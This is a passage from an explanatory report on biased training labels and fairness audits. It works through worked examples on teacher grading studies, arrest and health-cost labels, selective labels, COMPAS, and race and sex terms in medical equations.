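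Relabelling also adds errors, since some of the men and women whose labels changed had correct ones. Chen and Joo therefore proposed a training method that leaves the labels alone. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, f(X), before it predicts a label. The method takes three images at a time. The first two, X₁ and X₂, show the same muscle movements, and X₃ shows different ones. It adds a penalty, the triplet loss:

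max(0, ‖f(X₁) − f(X₂)‖² − ‖f(X₁) − f(X₃)‖² + α)

The penalty is zero once the images with matching movements are closer together than those with different movements, by at least a margin α. The network then minimises

ordinary prediction loss + λ × triplet loss

where a larger λ gives the muscle movements more influence relative to the recorded labels. This resembles individual fairness, with the movements defining which faces are similar.

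In five runs on samples of 20,000 images, the method reduced the average gap for happiness from 5.9 points to 0.6, while the best of four existing methods reduced it to 2.9. For anger, the method reduced the average gap from 6.4 points to 1.8, and the best existing method reduced it to 2.1. The gap under the new method had a standard deviation across runs of 2.0 points for happiness and 3.9 for anger, so its lead over the best alternative is uncertain, especially for anger.

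Any weakness in the muscle measure also affects the method. If women marked as smiling actually smile more often than men marked the same way, pulling their images together removes a real difference.

### School grades and blindly marked tests

Schools provide the largest datasets for this kind of comparison, because pupils in many countries receive both grades from their own teachers and scores on tests marked by people who don't know them.

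In *Discrimination Goes to School* (2014), Botelho, Madeira and Rangel studied about 350,000 eighth-graders in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Machines marked the multiple-choice tests, and teachers assigned grades without knowing the results. Black pupils were more likely than equally proficient white classmates to receive a failing grade in mathematics and less likely to receive a grade above the class median. The effect was equivalent to lowering their test scores by 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations. The published version, *Racial Discrimination in Grading* (2015), also controls for classroom behaviour and still reports lower mathematics grades for Black pupils.

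Botelho and colleagues found the gap among pupils whom a teacher was teaching for the first time, but no significant gap among pupils whom the teacher had taught in an earlier year. They read this as statistical discrimination, which should fade as a teacher gets to know a pupil. Chance error in the test does not explain this difference well, because it should affect both sets of pupils. The comparison could still be misleading if pupils who keep the same teacher differ from the rest in other ways.

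*Test scores, subjective assessment and stereotyping of ethnic minorities* (Burgess and Greaves, 2009) used about 2.3 million pupil records to compare the levels awarded by primary school teachers in England with levels on externally marked tests. Among pupils who reached level 4 in English, the expected standard, the teacher's level was lower than the test level for 12.4 percent of white pupils, 17.2 percent of Black Caribbean pupils and 20.2 percent of Pakistani pupils. In mathematics, the teacher's level was lower for 7.9 percent of white pupils but 6.0 percent of Chinese pupils.

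Some of these gaps shrank when Burgess and Greaves accounted for other characteristics, such as poverty, and compared pupils within the same school. The Pakistani gap in English fell from 5.9 points to 1.0, and the Black Caribbean gap from 4.0 to 2.5.

Test levels are also coarse. Level 4 includes pupils who barely reached it and pupils who nearly reached level 5. A group with a lower average will tend to have more of its level 4 pupils near the bottom, where an accurate teacher might reasonably choose level 3. A group with a higher average will tend to have more near the top, where the teacher might reasonably choose level 5. Coarse levels and chance error could therefore make low-scoring groups look under-assessed and high-scoring groups look over-assessed, even if stereotypes played no part.

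Burgess and Greaves propose that teachers form stereotypes from their school's experience with each group. As evidence, they show that teachers were less likely to under-assess a pupil if the pupil's ethnic group had done well at that school the year before. But teachers who judged each child accurately, without considering the group, would produce the same pattern, because a group's past results help to predict a pupil's ability when the pupil's own test level is an imperfect measure of it. Accounting for these past results also reduced the Black Caribbean gap only from 3.3 to 2.9 points.

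### How to correct for chance error

Van Huizen and colleagues use Dutch teachers' recommendations to show how to remove the effect of chance error. Teachers make these recommendations when pupils are about twelve, and they largely determine which type of secondary school a child attends. In 2016 the school inspectorate reported that teachers gave poorer children lower recommendations than richer children with the same test scores. The report started a public debate and contributed to a reform that reduced the teachers' role.

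The researchers found a similar gap among 148,019 pupils when they compared those with equal scores on a test at the end of fifth grade, the year before the recommendation. A pupil whose parents' income was one standard deviation higher was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be recommended for at least the college track, the middle of three main tracks.

The *instrumental-variable* method uses another test, here one from the middle of fifth grade. Its key assumption is that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other. The calculation has four steps.

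1. Predict the end-of-year score from the midyear score and parental income. Each extra SD on the midyear test predicts 0.887 SD more at the end of the year. Among pupils with equal midyear scores, each extra SD of income predicts another 0.031 SD.
2. Predict the recommendation from the same two facts. Each extra SD on the midyear test raises the chance of a college-track recommendation by 38.3 points, and each extra SD of income raises it by 3.0 points.
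3. Divide 38.3 by 0.887. The result, 43.2 points, is the effect of one SD of ability. The uncorrected estimate was 38.1, because a difference in scores that is partly luck has less effect on recommendations than a real difference in ability.
4. Multiply 0.031 by 43.2. This gives 1.3 points, the part of the 3.0-point income gap that reflects ability. The rest, 1.6 points before rounding, is the corrected gap.

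In effect, the method compares pupils whose expected abilities are equal instead of pupils whose scores are equal.

The *errors-in-variables* method starts with the test's reliability and calculates the effect of chance error directly. The amount to subtract is

w × (difference in average scores) × (1 − r)

This is the chance-error term from the formula for a gap at equal scores. Test scores are 0.229 SD higher for each extra SD of income, w is 43.3 points, and the reliability estimated from the midyear test is 0.880. The product is 43.3 × 0.229 × (1 − 0.880) = 1.2 points, which again reduces the gap from 2.8 to 1.6 points.

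Pupils' abilities may change between the two tests, which would distort the estimate of reliability. Van Huizen and colleagues therefore also used tests going back to second grade. The older a test was, the less well it predicted the fifth-grade score. The researchers fitted a straight line through these results and extended it to an imaginary test taken just before the real one. This gave a reliability of 0.899 and a corrected gap of 1.8 points. Across all the methods, chance error accounts for 35 to 43 percent of the original gap.

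Even such a reliable test can mislead this much because ability affects recommendations far more than income does at equal ability. The difference in average scores alone makes a college-track recommendation about 10 points more likely for each SD of income (43.3 × 0.229). Failing to remove 12 percent of that leaves 1.2 points, which is large compared with the estimated income effect of 2.8 points.

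Many modern tests report scores that a statistical model has already pulled towards the overall average to allow for luck. Van Huizen and colleagues prove that, at least in the standard case, this adjustment leaves the distortion of the gap exactly as large as before, because the model pulls everyone towards the same average, whereas the regression formula requires a different average for each group.

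Both methods assume that teachers respond to pupils' ability and not to chance error in their scores. That is doubtful here, since Dutch teachers see the scores, and 85 percent in one survey said they attached considerable or a lot of value to them. The published estimates are equally consistent with teachers averaging the midyear and end-of-year scores and also favouring richer pupils. In that case, the income gap would be about 2.4 points, and chance error would explain only about a sixth of the original gap.

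Even the corrected gap may not be bias, because the government expects teachers to consider motivation, attitude and classroom behaviour as well as test results. If those three factors differ by income, recommendations can differ by income too and still record what they are supposed to record.

### A racial gap that changes sign

Zhu (2024), in *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers' Evaluations of Student Achievement*, reports that the penalty for Black pupils in Brazil fell by about half when Botelho and colleagues corrected for chance error by using earlier test scores as an instrument. In Zhu's own data, from North Carolina, the correction reversed the gap.

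The state asked teachers to rate each pupil's mastery of mathematics and reading from 1 to 4, around the time of the annual tests and before the results arrived. It told them to judge achievement alone. A rating of 3 or 4 meant the pupil was proficient. Among classmates with the same test score, teachers were 0.4 percentage points less likely to rate Black pupils proficient than white pupils in mathematics, and 2.0 points less likely in reading.

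Zhu first used a simulation to show how much chance error in test scores could mislead. The simulated teachers were fair, rating pupils proficient whenever their true ability exceeded a fixed threshold. The two groups had the same averages and spread as the real mathematics scores of Black and white pupils, and the test had as much chance error as a state report had found. At equal test scores, these teachers appeared to rate Black pupils proficient 5.7 points less often than white pupils. With less than half as much error, the false gap was still 1.4 points.

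To correct the real data, Zhu used five instruments in turn: the pupil's score in the other subject, and the scores in each subject from one and two years earlier. Errors in the other subject's score may not be independent, because a child who is ill during the testing period may do badly in both subjects. A score from the previous year avoids this problem, but if it reflects what the child knew at the start of the year, it may also have shaped the teacher's impression. With all five instruments, teachers were more likely to rate Black pupils proficient than white pupils with the same test-based achievement, by 1.8 to 2.7 points in mathematics and 0.6 to 3.2 in reading.

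This agreement is good evidence that chance error produced the original penalty. It is weaker evidence that teachers favoured Black pupils, because all five instruments are tests of the same kind. If the tests consistently understate Black pupils' ability, using another such test as an instrument does not remove that bias.

Zhu tried to narrow down the possible explanations for the gap. Teachers rated poor pupils lower than other pupils of the same race with the same test-based achievement, which is evidence against the idea that they were making allowances for hardship. Zhu also found no difference in the size of the gap between Black and white teachers, which is evidence against the idea that white teachers had lower standards for Black pupils. Zhu thinks it more likely that the tests are biased against Black pupils or that teachers raised their ratings to give a socially acceptable answer.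 Teachers could do this freely because the ratings had no consequences for anyone.

### When grades contain more noise than the test

Bredtmann and colleagues compared grades and test scores in Germany without matching pupils on their scores. They divided each measure by its standard deviation (SD) to put both on the same scale, then compared the gaps between groups. Pupils who were born abroad or had a parent born abroad scored 0.62 SD below other pupils on the German test and 0.46 SD below them on the mathematics test. The gaps in teachers' grades were 0.26 SD smaller in German and 0.20 SD smaller in mathematics.

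This comparison avoids the false penalty that comes from matching on an unreliable score, but it does not remove the whole problem of chance error in the test, although the researchers argue that it does. Chance error also increases a measure's standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the gap. Suppose a perfect test shows a gap of 0.6 SD, and a fair teacher grades the same ability but adds random error with the same standard deviation as ability. The grades then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the standardised gap is 0.6 / 1.41, or about 0.42, so the teacher appears to have favoured the lower-scoring group by 0.18 SD.

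Random error in the grades could explain the whole result from Germany only if the grades were about a third as reliable as the tests. In the subject of German, for example, the gap in grades is 58 percent of the gap in test scores, and 0.58² is 0.34. Grades could be that unreliable across a whole country, because schools grade to different standards, and those differences act as error when we compare pupils from different schools. Bredtmann and colleagues converted the test scores into six grades with the same distribution as the real ones, and the result held. This rules out the coarseness of the grades as an explanation, but not random error in them.

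Their other estimates deal with the problem better. Among pupils in the same class with equal test scores, minority pupils' grades were 0.03 SD higher in German and 0.05 SD higher in mathematics. Random error in the grades makes these estimates less precise, and dividing by the standard deviation changes their size, but neither can turn a penalty into an advantage. Random error in the test lowers the estimates. When the researchers corrected for it in German, using each pupil's mathematics or English score as an instrument, the advantage rose to 0.10 SD.

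The teachers therefore do seem to have graded minority pupils more generously relative to their test scores, but the difference within a class is much smaller than 0.26 SD. Minority pupils were more often in classes with lenient grading, and allowing for this removed about half of the narrowing. There was no narrowing in classes with a below-median share of minority pupils. A dataset that combines grades from many schools would contain the part of the difference due to lenient classes even if no teacher treated the two groups differently.

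Bredtmann and colleagues suggest that teachers compensate pupils for disadvantages. They note that teachers also narrowed the gap for majority pupils whose parents had little education, by 0.17 SD in German and 0.15 SD in mathematics. This is not clear evidence of compensation, because noisy grades would narrow the gap for any group with low scores. A comparison between teachers is more persuasive. In German, the gap narrowed by 0.32 SD among teachers who said they demanded less from weak pupils and by 0.18 SD among the others. In mathematics, the corresponding difference was small and not significant.

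The table shows how correcting for chance error changed the estimates in the studies that attempted it.

| Study | Comparison | Gap at equal test scores | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botelho and colleagues | Black and white pupils, mathematics grades, Brazil | Lower for Black pupils | Lower, by about half as much |
| Zhu | Black and white pupils, mathematics ratings, United States | 0.4 points lower for Black pupils | 1.8–2.7 points higher |
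| Zhu | Black and white pupils, reading ratings, United States | 2.0 points lower for Black pupils | 0.6–3.2 points higher |
| Van Huizen and colleagues | Poorer and richer pupils, recommendations, Netherlands | 2.8 points lower per SD of income | 1.6–1.8 points lower |
| Bredtmann and colleagues | Minority and majority pupils, German grades, Germany | 0.03 SD higher for minority pupils | 0.10 SD higher |

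Every correction moves the estimate in favour of the group with the lower average score, as the formula predicts. This report has no corrected estimate for the English study by Burgess and Greaves, but correction could change the sign of its smaller gaps too.

### Is the test itself biased?

Neither correction can show whether the test understates one group's ability. Such a test makes teachers' grading of that group look more generous than it is, which can hide harsh grading. In the German data, a test that understated minority pupils' ability by about 0.10 SD would account for their whole corrected advantage (the advantage of 0.097 divided by 0.931, the corrected effect of one SD of ability on grades).

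Language is the most obvious way this could happen. Children who are still learning German may manage well in class, where they can ask the teacher what a question means, but struggle with a printed test. Bredtmann and colleagues examined this with an English test, where weak German should matter less. Minority pupils' scores were closer to other pupils' on that test than on the German one, yet teachers' grades still narrowed the gap further. Grades also narrowed the gap for minority pupils who spoke only German at home, but by less. Language therefore explains some of the result but probably not all.

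Effort could matter too, since the German tests had no consequences for the pupils. If minority pupils had tried less hard than others, the tests would have understated their ability. However, Bredtmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that minority pupils make relatively more effort on tests of this kind.

Results can also differ by school subject. *Stereotyping and ethnicity gaps in teacher assigned grades* (Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe, 2024) compared grades based on predictions by teachers in England with grades from blindly marked exams. Teachers' grades favoured ethnic minority pupils over white British pupils in mathematics but disadvantaged them in English. A general prejudice against minorities, or a general wish to help them, should have moved grades in both subjects in the same direction.

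A third measure can help show whether the teacher or the test is at fault. If pupils with equal test scores do equally well in the next stage of school, whichever group they belong to, the test is probably a fair predictor of performance at that stage. If one group does better, the test may have understated that group's ability. But later success can depend on the grades themselves, because they affect which school or class a pupil enters.

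### Why real grades can disagree with experiments

In Sprietsma's randomised experiment in Germany, a Turkish name lowered an essay's grade by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The corrected estimate from German report cards is an advantage of about the same size for minority pupils. Both results can be right because the first concerns grades on individual essays and the second concerns report-card grades.

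The experiment measured how teachers responded to a name on a single piece of work. A report grade covers half a year and gives written exams and oral participation roughly equal weight. A teacher might mark an essay down because of a Turkish name and still grade a Turkish pupil leniently at the end of term. The two studies also compared different groups. Sprietsma used only German and Turkish names, whereas Bredtmann and colleagues counted anyone with a foreign-born parent as a minority pupil, and only about a fifth of these pupils were Turkish.

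The Brazilian contrast between new and returning pupils suggests that how well teachers know their pupils may matter too. Botelho and colleagues add that teachers in a one-off experiment may behave differently from teachers whose grades have lifelong consequences for a child.

Comparing grades with tests can also miss discrimination that happened earlier. If a teacher expects little of a pupil in September and teaches that pupil less, the pupil may know less by the test in June. The grade and the test score will then both be low and accurate. An auditor who matches pupils on the June test will find no gap, although the teacher's treatment of the pupil caused the low score. Randomised grading experiments miss this too, because they start with work pupils have already done.

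## Historical records and rules that label groups differently

Many training labels come from institutions' routine records. Court databases record whether police arrested a defendant again, and insurers' files record what a patient's care cost. Developers often treat these records as if they directly measured crime and illness. Other labels come from formulas. Some medical formulas have included race or sex, so two patients with identical test results could receive different diagnoses.

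### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Many American courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the models behind the scores learn to predict whether police will arrest the defendant again. To find out whether rearrest is a biased label, a researcher needs a record of people's conduct that doesn't come from arrests.

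Smartphone location data provide an independent measure of speeding. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compared the speeds of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida with the state's records of speeding citations. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Part of such gaps may be due to where police patrol. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (2022), Cai, Gaebler and colleagues used driving data from ten American cities. They found that speeding was about equally common whatever a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but that police in several cities concentrated on non-white neighbourhoods.

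*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* cites survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often.

Violent crime shows the opposite pattern. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. The table gives the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

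| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| All | 56 | 42 |

Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but when the two areas are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points lower for Black offenders. A dataset that doesn't record where each assault happened would therefore show a large racial gap in arrests for the same offense.

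Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out unreported crimes.

The direction of the label bias therefore depends on the offence. A label that counts any new arrest probably overstates Black defendants' reoffending relative to white defendants' for drug and traffic offences, and may understate it for assault and robbery. The overall bias depends on the mix of offences in the data.

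### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs, then offer those patients extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

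The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. Yet costs were almost the same, averaging $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients in the top 5 percent of scores. An auditor who checked the scores against the recorded label would have found them well calibrated.

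The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons, including barriers such as transport and work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Li and colleagues call this kind of label bias a construct gap, because the costs are accurate but measure something other than what the hospital wanted to know.

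Black patients may also have been sicker at equal scores because they were sicker on average, with 1.9 active illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients. By the regression formula, a score that predicts illness imperfectly and ignores race would produce this gap even if the label were perfect. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, all without race, that differed only in what they predicted.

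| Label used for training | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The patients it selected accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness, so they were a better fit for a programme meant for sick patients.

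The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Since the features stayed the same, the original label must have caused most of the gap. The rest could come from the cost component of the new label or from imperfect prediction.

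The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because a condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the measured gap.

### Labels that exist only for accepted people

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it releases the defendant. Researchers call labels that are recorded only after certain decisions *selective labels*. They can mislead an auditor even if every recorded label is correct.

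Suppose 200 people with identical files apply for loans, 100 from group a and 100 from group b. Loan officers also meet the applicants and learn things the files don't contain. The officers are stricter with group b.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay if approved | 70 | 70 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 60 | 36 |

The recorded repayment rate is 75 percent in group a (60 of 80) and 90 percent in group b (36 of 40), although the true rate is 70 percent in both. The officers' bias against group b makes its recorded labels look better, because they approved only its safest applicants. A model trained on the approved loans with group membership as an input would favour group b.

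The officers approved 86 percent of the people in group a who would have repaid (60 of 70), but only 51 percent of those in group b (36 of 70). An auditor who looks only at the records of approved loans cannot see this unfairness, because the officers approved everyone in them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in equal opportunity among accepted people is therefore always zero.

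One possible remedy is to predict the missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when an auditor compares the groups' repayment rates, this distorts the result by

(b's rejection rate × b's prediction error) − (a's rejection rate × a's prediction error)

where the prediction error is the predicted minus the true repayment rate among rejected people. If the auditor assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones, the errors are about 33 points in group b and 25 in group a. The distortion is 0.6 × 33 − 0.2 × 25 = 15 points, which is exactly the false gap between 75 and 90 percent.

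The assumption fails here because the officers used information that is missing from the files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops methods both with and without this assumption. Without it, the records show only that the true repayment rate in group b is between 36 percent, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and 96 percent, if all of them would have. A bank could narrow the range by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally reject, at the cost of some bad loans.

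### How much hidden reoffending would change the findings on COMPAS?

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score's errors differed by race in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no recorded new offence, COMPAS rated 45 percent of Black and 23 percent of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those with a recorded new offence, it rated 28 percent of Black and 48 percent of white defendants low risk. Critics replied that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same rate of recorded reoffending. Both sides used police records as the true label of reoffending.

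*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* examines how many "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being arrested, it would take to change these conclusions. For simplicity, the main analysis assumes that the labels of Black defendants are correct and that only white defendants have hidden reoffences. The number of hidden reoffences therefore represents how much more reoffending police miss among white defendants than among Black defendants.

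About 39 of every 100 white defendants are recorded as reoffending. If another 12 reoffended without being arrested, the rate would be about the same for white and Black defendants. The effect on COMPAS's error rates depends on how it had rated those 12 people, and it is bounded by the cases where it had rated all of them high risk or all of them low risk.

| Defendants and labels | Reoffenders rated low risk | Non-reoffenders rated medium or high risk |
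|---|---|---|
| White, recorded labels | 48% | 23% |
| White, 12 hidden reoffenders, all rated low | 60% | 29% |
| White, 12 hidden reoffenders, all rated medium or high | 37% | 4% |
| Black, recorded labels | 28% | 45% |

COMPAS gave a low rating to about 18.7 of the 39 recorded white reoffenders. If it also gave low ratings to all 12 unrecorded ones, it missed 30.7 of 51, or 60 percent. Neither error rate for white defendants can reach the level for Black defendants, however COMPAS rated the 12. The racial differences in error rates would therefore remain even if both groups reoffended equally, and for most possible ratings of the 12, at least one difference would grow.

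The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is less robust. If 4 percent of white defendants are hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail a standard statistical test of calibration, depending on how they are distributed among the scores. At about 7 percent, which would mean police missed about 15 percent of white reoffenders (7 of 46), it would fail however they are distributed. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough for it to fail if all of them had a score of 8. These tests show whether a difference is statistically detectable, not whether it is large enough to matter to defendants.

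Undetected reoffending could also make a fair score look biased. A model built on Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, but it could have been calibrated if police had missed 1,001 white reoffenders, 6.9 percent of the true total. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores would have introduced a bias.

The evidence on violent crime complicates these results, because police arrested a smaller share of Black than of white violent offenders. An audit of scores that predict violent rearrest should therefore also test what happens if more of the reoffenders who were not arrested are Black.

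Auditors must make an assumption about the record before choosing a fairness test. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, start from the principle that a model's predictions should not differ between groups by more than the true labels do. If the groups truly reoffend at equal rates, this principle requires demographic parity. If the records are accurate, it supports equalized odds. COMPAS violates the principle under either assumption. It rated about 59 percent of Black defendants and 34 percent of white defendants medium or high risk, a gap of 25 percentage points, while recorded reoffending differed by about 12 points.

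### Why an extra feature can make predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a feature to a model can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. With accurate labels and enough data, an extra feature should not make predictions worse.

Two people may have the same number of past arrests, though only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so this person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, this person is also less likely to commit another. But heavy policing makes another arrest more likely, so a model trained on arrests will raise this person's risk score, even though their lower chance of committing another crime should reduce it.

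Their theorem covers this case. Suppose predictions are linear in a feature z. If, among people with the same other features, z is positively related to the recorded label but negatively related to the true label, or the reverse, then leaving z out makes predictions of the true label more accurate.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated population in which past arrests depend on policing and past offending, and future arrests on policing and future offending. Each variable has a variance of 1, the strength of each link is 0.4, and past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on offending, their equations imply these average squared errors:

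| Prediction based on | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| No features (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding neighbourhood as a variable improves predictions of arrests, so a developer who tests the model on recorded labels would keep the variable. But the model then predicts offending worse than giving everyone the same score would.

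This can happen only when errors in the label depend on the features. If the errors are random and unrelated to the features, extra features still help. A developer can calculate how a feature relates to the recorded label, but usually doesn't know how it relates to the true label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore suggest collecting true labels for a small sample, or testing a range of assumptions.

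They also tested the idea on the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted costs from 150 features, including past costs and demographic facts. Another used only the 128 features that described current health. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Dropping features thus reduced the harm from a biased label, even though the label itself stayed the same.

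### Kidney and lung equations with a race term

Arrest and cost labels treat groups differently without naming them. Some medical equations did so openly.

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Doctors measure its concentration and use an equation to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. A low GFR means poor kidney function. In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their GFR is 20 or lower.

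The equation that many laboratories adopted after 2009, called CKD-EPI, multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. For a man whose creatinine level, c, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

GFR = 141 × (c / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 2021 version has no race term:

GFR = 142 × (c / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, so that c / 0.9 is 4.

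- Old equation, not Black: 141 × 0.187 × 0.704 = 18.6
- Old equation, Black: 18.6 × 1.159 = 21.5
- New equation, any race: 142 × 0.189 × 0.733 = 19.7

Under the old equation, a white man with this result could begin to accumulate waiting time, but a Black man could not until his creatinine rose to about 3.8. Under the new equation, both qualify. Since 2023, American transplant rules have required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation delayed. By early 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received corrections, averaging two years.

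The race term had an empirical basis. Researchers in the studies behind the equation also measured GFR directly, by tracking how fast the kidneys cleared a tracer, and found that Black participants had higher creatinine on average at the same measured GFR. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared the old and new estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 other people. The table gives the median errors.

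| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the race term | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation gives the same estimate for the same creatinine level regardless of group, but the difference in error between the groups grew from 3.2 to 7.5 points. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, which can delay treatment. The new one underestimates it, which can bring treatment forward but can also lead doctors to withhold a drug or reject a kidney donor unnecessarily.

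A better measurement reduces this conflict. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. This suggests that race was partly a proxy for attributes missing from the old equation.

To test lung function, a doctor compares the volume a patient blows into a spirometer with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many equations set the expected volume 10 to 15 percent lower for Black patients. Suppose it is 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If both blow 3.0 litres, the white man reaches 75 percent of his expected volume and the Black man 88 percent. With a cutoff of 80 percent, only the white man's lungs count as impaired.

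The lower expected values came from measurements of apparently healthy Black people. But if pollution, poverty or poor nutrition had reduced their lung capacity, the equation would treat that damage as normal. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral equation. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the change would increase diagnoses of one type of lung impairment by 141 percent among Black Americans and reduce them by 69 percent among white Americans. Although many diagnoses would change, the equations with and without race ranked people's risk of symptoms, respiratory disease and death about equally well.

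### Cases where a group-specific reading may be more accurate

The 2021 kidney equation still includes sex. A 50-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 3.6 has an estimated GFR of 14.8, compared with 19.7 for a man of the same age and creatinine level. Including sex has attracted much less objection than including race did, because women have less muscle on average and produce less creatinine. A single equation for both sexes would overestimate women's kidney function and underestimate men's.

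In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues report that among defendants in the Broward County data with a COMPAS risk score of 7, fewer than 50 percent of women reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who applies the same cutoff to everyone would therefore detain some women whose recorded risk is lower than that of men the judge releases. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a version of COMPAS that takes sex into account because this made the scores more accurate.

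These labels also come from police records. Suppose that 60 percent of both men and women with a score of 7 truly reoffended, and that the men's labels were correct. Police would have to miss a sixth of the women's reoffending for the women's recorded rate to be 50 percent. Victims also report far more male than female offenders in surveys, so policing probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the sexes. But the surveys concern base rates, so they can't show how reoffending differs between men and women with equal scores.

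Doctors also use different thresholds for men and women when they diagnose heart attacks. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and healthy women have lower levels than healthy men. One common test sets the upper limit of normal at 34 nanograms per litre for men and 16 for women. A level of 25 is therefore normal for a man but high for a woman.

In 2015, Anoop Shah and colleagues compared these limits with the single threshold of 50 that doctors then used. The sex-specific limits raised the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack from 11 to 22 percent, and of men from 19 to 21 percent. Doctors did not see the results for women with levels between 17 and 49, so these women did not count as having had a heart attack. Within a year, 25 percent of them had died or had another heart attack, compared with 4 percent of women with lower levels and 24 percent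 of those with levels above 50.

This is good evidence that the threshold of 50 was too high for women. It is weaker evidence for separate limits for women and men, because a lower limit for everyone would also have identified most of these women. In a later trial with more than 48,000 patients, the new test with sex-specific limits found many more women with heart damage, but their outcomes did not detectably improve, and doctors continued to treat them less often than men.

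### Evidence that can justify or undermine a group term

An equation that uses group can be tested by comparing people with the same reading x in different groups. If their outcomes differ by group, a group-specific reading is more accurate on average. The test requires an outcome that is independent of the rule and recorded equally well in both groups. Directly measured GFR comes close to meeting these conditions, while rearrest may not. A lower average reading in one group is not enough to justify using group in the equation, because it could reflect worse health, as the lung equations show.

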